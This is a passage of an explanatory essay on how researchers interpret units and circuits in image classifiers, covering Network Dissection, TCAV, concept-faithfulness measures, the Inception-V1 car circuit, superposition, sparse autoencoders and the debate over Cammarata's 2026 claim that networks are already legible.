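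This is closely related to the older objective. The most probable image under q maximizes β × s(x) + log p(x), which is a response minus a penalty for being unusual. The method improves on the older one by basing the penalty on a model of natural images instead of a crude measure such as roughness, and by producing a range of images instead of one extreme. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average response, q stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. They drew the samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model.

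A good model of natural images also captures which objects tend to appear together. If dumbbells usually appear with arms, p(x) will be higher for an image with both than for a dumbbell alone, whatever the network responds to. Making the images more realistic therefore makes it harder to distinguish what the network responds to from what usually appears with it, which is the problem optimisation was supposed to solve.

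Neither paper lists passing Geirhos and colleagues' check among its main results. VITAL would probably do better on it than older methods, because it makes the network's responses resemble those to real photographs. For the same reason, passing would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method not designed to do this. VITAL might also fail, because it matches how strong the responses are but not where in the picture they occur, and the check compares both.

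## Reading the units and circuits inside a classifier

If a classifier labels a photograph "car" because it has detected wheels, some part of the network must respond to wheels, and later parts must use that response to compute the car score. A generated image gives some evidence about what a unit responds to, but none about how the rest of the network uses the response. Researchers therefore also compare units' responses with the labels on photographs and trace the connections between units.

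### Matching units with words

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, pairs units with words automatically. It needs photographs in which every region has a name, such as "wheel" or "grass". For each unit, a computer marks the places where the unit responds most strongly, then checks how well they match the regions for each word:

overlap = area in both / area in either

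Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 900,000 pixels across the collection, wheels cover 1,000,000, and 600,000 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 600,000 divided by the 1,300,000 pixels that belong to either, or 0.46. If no other word has a higher overlap, the unit gets the label "wheel". Bau and colleagues used this method to find the airplane detector in their scene classifier.

The method is quick and gives a number that others can check, but it can only assign labels from its existing list. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) connects this limit to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that the best explanation on a list may still be false because the true one may be missing. A unit that detects dark rings near the ground would probably be labeled "wheel" if nobody had marked dark rings.

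Real collections have such gaps. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found that their network had a concept for ships' masts, which the standard labels for object parts left out, and another for the blaze on a dog's face, for which the labels were too coarse.

### Testing a direction

A network may spread its response to wheels over many units, none of which matches the word "wheel" well. Been Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to look for combinations of units. The user collects pictures of wheels and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to one hidden layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the layer's responses to the two sets. The concept vector v is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the wheel responses.

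The next step is to ask whether moving the layer's responses a little in that direction would raise the car score. For a photograph x, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of responses in the layer, h computes the car score from them, and ∇h lists how much the score would change if each response rose slightly. The TCAV score is the share of car photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

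For example, take a layer with two units and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Car photograph | ∇h for the two units | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | 1, −0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | −1, 0.5 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | 0.5, 1 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Photograph B counts as much as A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. A direction learned from meaningless pictures could also score 0.75 by chance, so researchers repeat the test with random sets of pictures and compare the results.

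TCAV comes closer than Network Dissection to testing whether the network uses wheels, because it measures how the car score changes along the wheel direction. But it relies on a gradient, so like the simplest heatmaps it can miss the contribution of wheels that have already raised the score as far as they can. TCAV also detects only what a flat boundary can separate, so it could miss information about wheels that the network might encode in a more complex way.

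Räz reports that Kim and colleagues could separate simple concepts, such as colours, accurately in early layers, but separated more complex ones, such as gender, better in later layers. This fits the usual account of deep networks, in which later layers combine what earlier layers detect.

### Fifty pictures of wheels

Räz mainly objects that examples show which things belong to a concept but don't determine what the concept means. Fifty pictures of wheels are also pictures of round things and of things that touch the road. A direction that separates them from random pictures could stand for any of these, and its TCAV score would be the same whichever one it stood for.

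The user can rule out some of the alternatives by choosing the random pictures carefully. If those include dinner plates, a direction that stands only for roundness will no longer separate the two sets well. But nobody can think of every alternative, and Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, complains that the field has concentrated on inventing new methods and neglected the choice of pictures.

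Räz suggests applying several methods to the same network because "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". If Network Dissection, TCAV and feature visualisation all indicate that the network detects wheels, their agreement is better evidence than any one result. But the methods must not share the same source of error. If every wheel in the photographs is black, all three may identify a detector of black rings as a wheel detector. Räz also recommends artificial pictures, which would let researchers vary colour and roundness separately.

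Räz traces this objection to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that a linguist watching speakers of an unknown language point at things could never be certain what their words referred to. Linguists still manage to translate because they can watch how people use a word in new situations. Researchers can likewise test a wheel unit on new pictures, so Räz's argument is better as a warning against naming a unit from one set of pictures than as proof that nobody could ever name it.

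### Explanations that don't predict the score

Some newer methods find concepts without a list of words or a user's examples. They group patches of photographs that produce similar responses in a hidden layer, so one group may contain tyres and another headlights. They then calculate how important each group is for a label. The result looks convincing because a person can see rows of tyres and headlights beside the word "car".

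Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, checked whether such explanations account for the network's scores. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by its importance to a label and adds up the results. If an image has a wheel value of 3 and a window value of 1, and their importances for "car" are 2 and 1.5, the car score implied by the explanation is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. The explanation is faithful if the network's actual scores are close to the implied ones across labels and images.

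Developers had used more lenient tests. Some converted the concepts back into the layer's original numbers and let the network compute the score from those, which a person looking at pictures of tyres cannot do. Others deleted a concept and measured the drop in accuracy, but deleting one concept without disturbing others is hard, and networks behave unpredictably on the resulting unnatural inputs.

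Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of explanation quality by starting with a perfect explanation and making it random. One earlier measure still gave a perfect result when the importances were random, because it never used them. A version of another matched the network's top label only 9% of the time with the perfect explanation, but 98% of the time with a random one. With random importances, SURF still matched the top label 97.5% of the time, but the correlation between its ranking of all the labels and the network's fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

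By this measure, many visually appealing explanations turned out to be unfaithful. A bad result means that the list of concepts shown to the user doesn't account for the decision. The network may still have a wheel detector, because SURF examines only the last step, from the final hidden layer to the scores.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried to close this gap by building concepts into the classifier, so that each label's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one example, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The network also used a single wheel concept for several labels, and Räz takes this kind of sharing as a sign of inferential relations. But the method guarantees only the size of each contribution, and someone still has to look at pictures to decide that a concept should be called "wheel".

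### A car made of windows and wheels

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues followed the weights from one unit to the next. They used the term "circuit" for a group of connected units that computes something identifiable. Their best-known example is a car detector in the middle layers of Inception-V1. The detector gets much of its input from units that seem to detect windows, car bodies and wheels.

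The weights also depend on position. Windows increase the car unit's response in the upper half of the area it covers and reduce it in the lower half, and wheels do the opposite. Suppose each weight is +2 in the half where the part belongs and −1 in the other half, and the window and wheel units each respond at 3. An upright car gives 6 + 6 = 12. An upside-down car gives −3 − 3 = −6, which ReLU turns into zero.

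The circuit is stronger evidence than a generated image of a car, which shows only one thing that excites the unit. It explains why a car excites the unit and predicts the unit's response to other pictures, such as an upside-down car or one with its wheels painted out. Researchers can also cut the connection from the wheel unit and see whether the car unit responds less. The names given to the units also support each other. If the "wheel" unit really detected dogs' noses, it would be a strange coincidence that its weights to the car unit were positive just where a car's wheels should be.

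The circuit also partly answers Duede's objection that a layer might represent only the layer before it. The weights favor windows above wheels, as in real cars, and the previous layer alone would not explain that arrangement. Räz's problem remains, though, because a detector for dark rings would fit the same place in the circuit as a detector for wheels. The diagram also leaves out many of each unit's inputs, and the weak ones may matter when added together.

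Circuits are easiest to trace near the input image, where there are few layers to follow. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the first 1,056 units into groups and shows, for example, how curve detectors combine into detectors of small circles.

### One unit for cats and cars

Later layers were much harder to read. One unit in Inception-V1, 4e:55, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call units with several meanings polysemantic. This unit's activity alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish a cat from a car, so "cat detector" and "car detector" are both misleading names.

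Olah and colleagues' explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of values across the units. For example, two units whose values can be negative could record a cat as (1, 0), a car as (−0.5, 0.87) and a teapot as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a car, a later unit multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. Other units check for the cat and the teapot in the same way, using the numbers for those objects, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

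| What the picture shows | Values of the two units | Cat reading | Car reading | Teapot reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat, car and teapot | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works well if the three rarely appear together, but fails completely when they all do. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since a value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean a car or a teapot.

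*Zoom In* offered one circuit as direct evidence. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over several dog detectors in the next, as if the network were storing information about cars in units used mostly to detect other things. An early article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series from the AI company Anthropic, said that the hypothesis had helped researchers find structure in networks, but that no earlier work was known to have unambiguously demonstrated it.

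Polysemantic units don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. For example, a layer with two units might represent a cat by raising the activation of both, and a car by raising the first and lowering the second. The first unit then responds to both cats and cars, even though the layer has enough units to give each its own.

### Unmixing the units

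The usual response to superposition is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the responses in one layer of the first. It learns a long list of directions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and describes each response x as

x ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate copy of x but forces most of the amounts u to be zero. If a layer mixes cats and cars, one direction may then come to represent cats and another cars.

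Researchers had found units in Inception-V1 that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps, and to split some polysemantic units into simpler parts. The gaps had suggested which detectors might be missing, so finding some of them is better evidence than finding a set of features that merely look sensible.

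*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a circuit in later layers in which features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed a feature for animal faces. The face feature then feeds a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dogs' legs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues examined about 6,600 features from vision transformers and found a similar progression from simple patterns to objects. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split polysemantic units by a different method, separating the circuits that lead into each one.

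But a sparse autoencoder is another trained network, and it reproduces the classifier's activations only approximately. A "wheel" direction might be something the classifier uses, or it might be a product of the autoencoder's training. To find out which, researchers have to change the amount of that feature in the classifier and see whether its labels change.

### Cammarata's second look

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, wrote that Inception-V1 was hard to read because of ordinary faults in its design, and that weak tools made those faults look worse. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

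The main evidence comes from retraining. When Cammarata and Olah first studied Inception-V1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata then trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99–100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press article about the essay, gives ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, as an example of a modern architecture with units this easy to interpret.

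Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they lack capacity, since the small versions should then have mixed them most. According to Leiphone, Cammarata also cut an early layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. All ten units were still interpretable, and one had replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles.

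Räz had discussed a similar pattern in languages with few colour words, where each word covers more shades. Räz thought that polysemantic units might show what happens when a network has too little room and two concepts merge. Cammarata's small networks seem to have behaved more like those languages.

The famous examples also look different now:

| Example | Reading in *Zoom In* | Cammarata's new reading, as Leiphone describes it |
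|---|---|---|
| unit 4e:55 | responds to cats' faces and fronts of cars | responds to V shapes |
| "dog" units that receive the car signal | store the car among unrelated units | detect things that face the camera and are symmetrical |

Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also excite 4e:55, and round things suppress it. This favours the new reading, which covers pictures that "cats and cars" doesn't. Leiphone attributes the old reading of the "dog" units partly to how the images were generated. ImageNet has so many dogs that optimisation tended to produce dog-like images, whatever the unit detected.

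Cammarata's more direct argument about the car circuit is that if the car feature were hidden among the dog units, some later unit would have to recover it from the right combination of them, and Cammarata found no unit that did. On the new reading, facing the camera is a useful property that both cars and dogs can have, and the network passes it on to the circuits for each. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature hidden in the way *Zoom In* described.

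Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a unit comes to respond to more things during training, each an extension of an earlier one. In Leiphone's example, a unit first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

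With enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story linking flowers to broccoli is weak evidence for this explanation. Better evidence would show that the unit actually went through those steps during training. Cammarata retrained the original Inception-V1, followed the least legible units available, and reports that they did spread to neighbouring features. Another test would be to retrain a network many times and see whether the same kinds of things keep ending up together, since superposition would allow many different combinations.

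The 99–100% figure describes a redesigned network, so it shows that a classifier can be legible without being smaller, but not that all classifiers already are. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing. "V shape" is a single description that covers both foxes and fireboats, which a stricter judge might count separately. Cammarata accepts that such percentages depend on this choice, but thinks the reason things share a unit matters more.

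### Replies to Cammarata

Researchers disagreed about how much the essay changed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

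Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible because one concerns the largest models and the other a small image classifier. Most of the detailed work since October has also been about language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, report that single units in these models are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

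*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 language models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each unit were easy to name, there would be far too many for a person to follow at once. The same could be true of a large image classifier, and a complete list of its legible units might help as little as a complete list of its multiplications.

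Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position, expecting superposition in the shared channel that every transformer layer reads from and adds to, but not in the units themselves. If this is right, the units of a vision transformer might be interpretable while the signals passed between them are not. Inception-V1 has no such channel, so results from it can't show whether Linsefors is right.

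### From wheels to cars

Suppose researchers find a unit in a classifier that responds to wheels of every colour but not to plates, and the car score drops when they switch it off. That would be good evidence that the network represents wheels and uses them to recognise cars. It would count against the suspicion that the network relies only on roads or paint texture, and it would help show that the network meets Freeborn's requirement that a system use an adequate model of its target.

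Finding a unit that detects wheels wouldn't show that the network knows what wheels are for. The unit raises the score for "car", but nothing in a plain classifier connects wheels with rolling, or a missing wheel with a car that can't be driven. On Boge's view, the unit could still be a stand-in for a concept, while on Brandom's, the network would still only be labelling.

Being able to read a network doesn't show that it understands what it sees, since a one-layer classifier is easy to read too. Reading a network can even weaken the case that it understands, as may have happened with unit 4e:55. If Cammarata is right, the unit makes sense after all, but it detects a V shape, which is simpler than either a cat or a car.

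The car circuit in *Zoom In* has a similar limit. Its weights put windows above wheels, so it represents something true about how cars look. A car on its roof would activate the circuit less, and the network might label it as something else. A person would still know it was a car, and would probably check whether anyone was inside.
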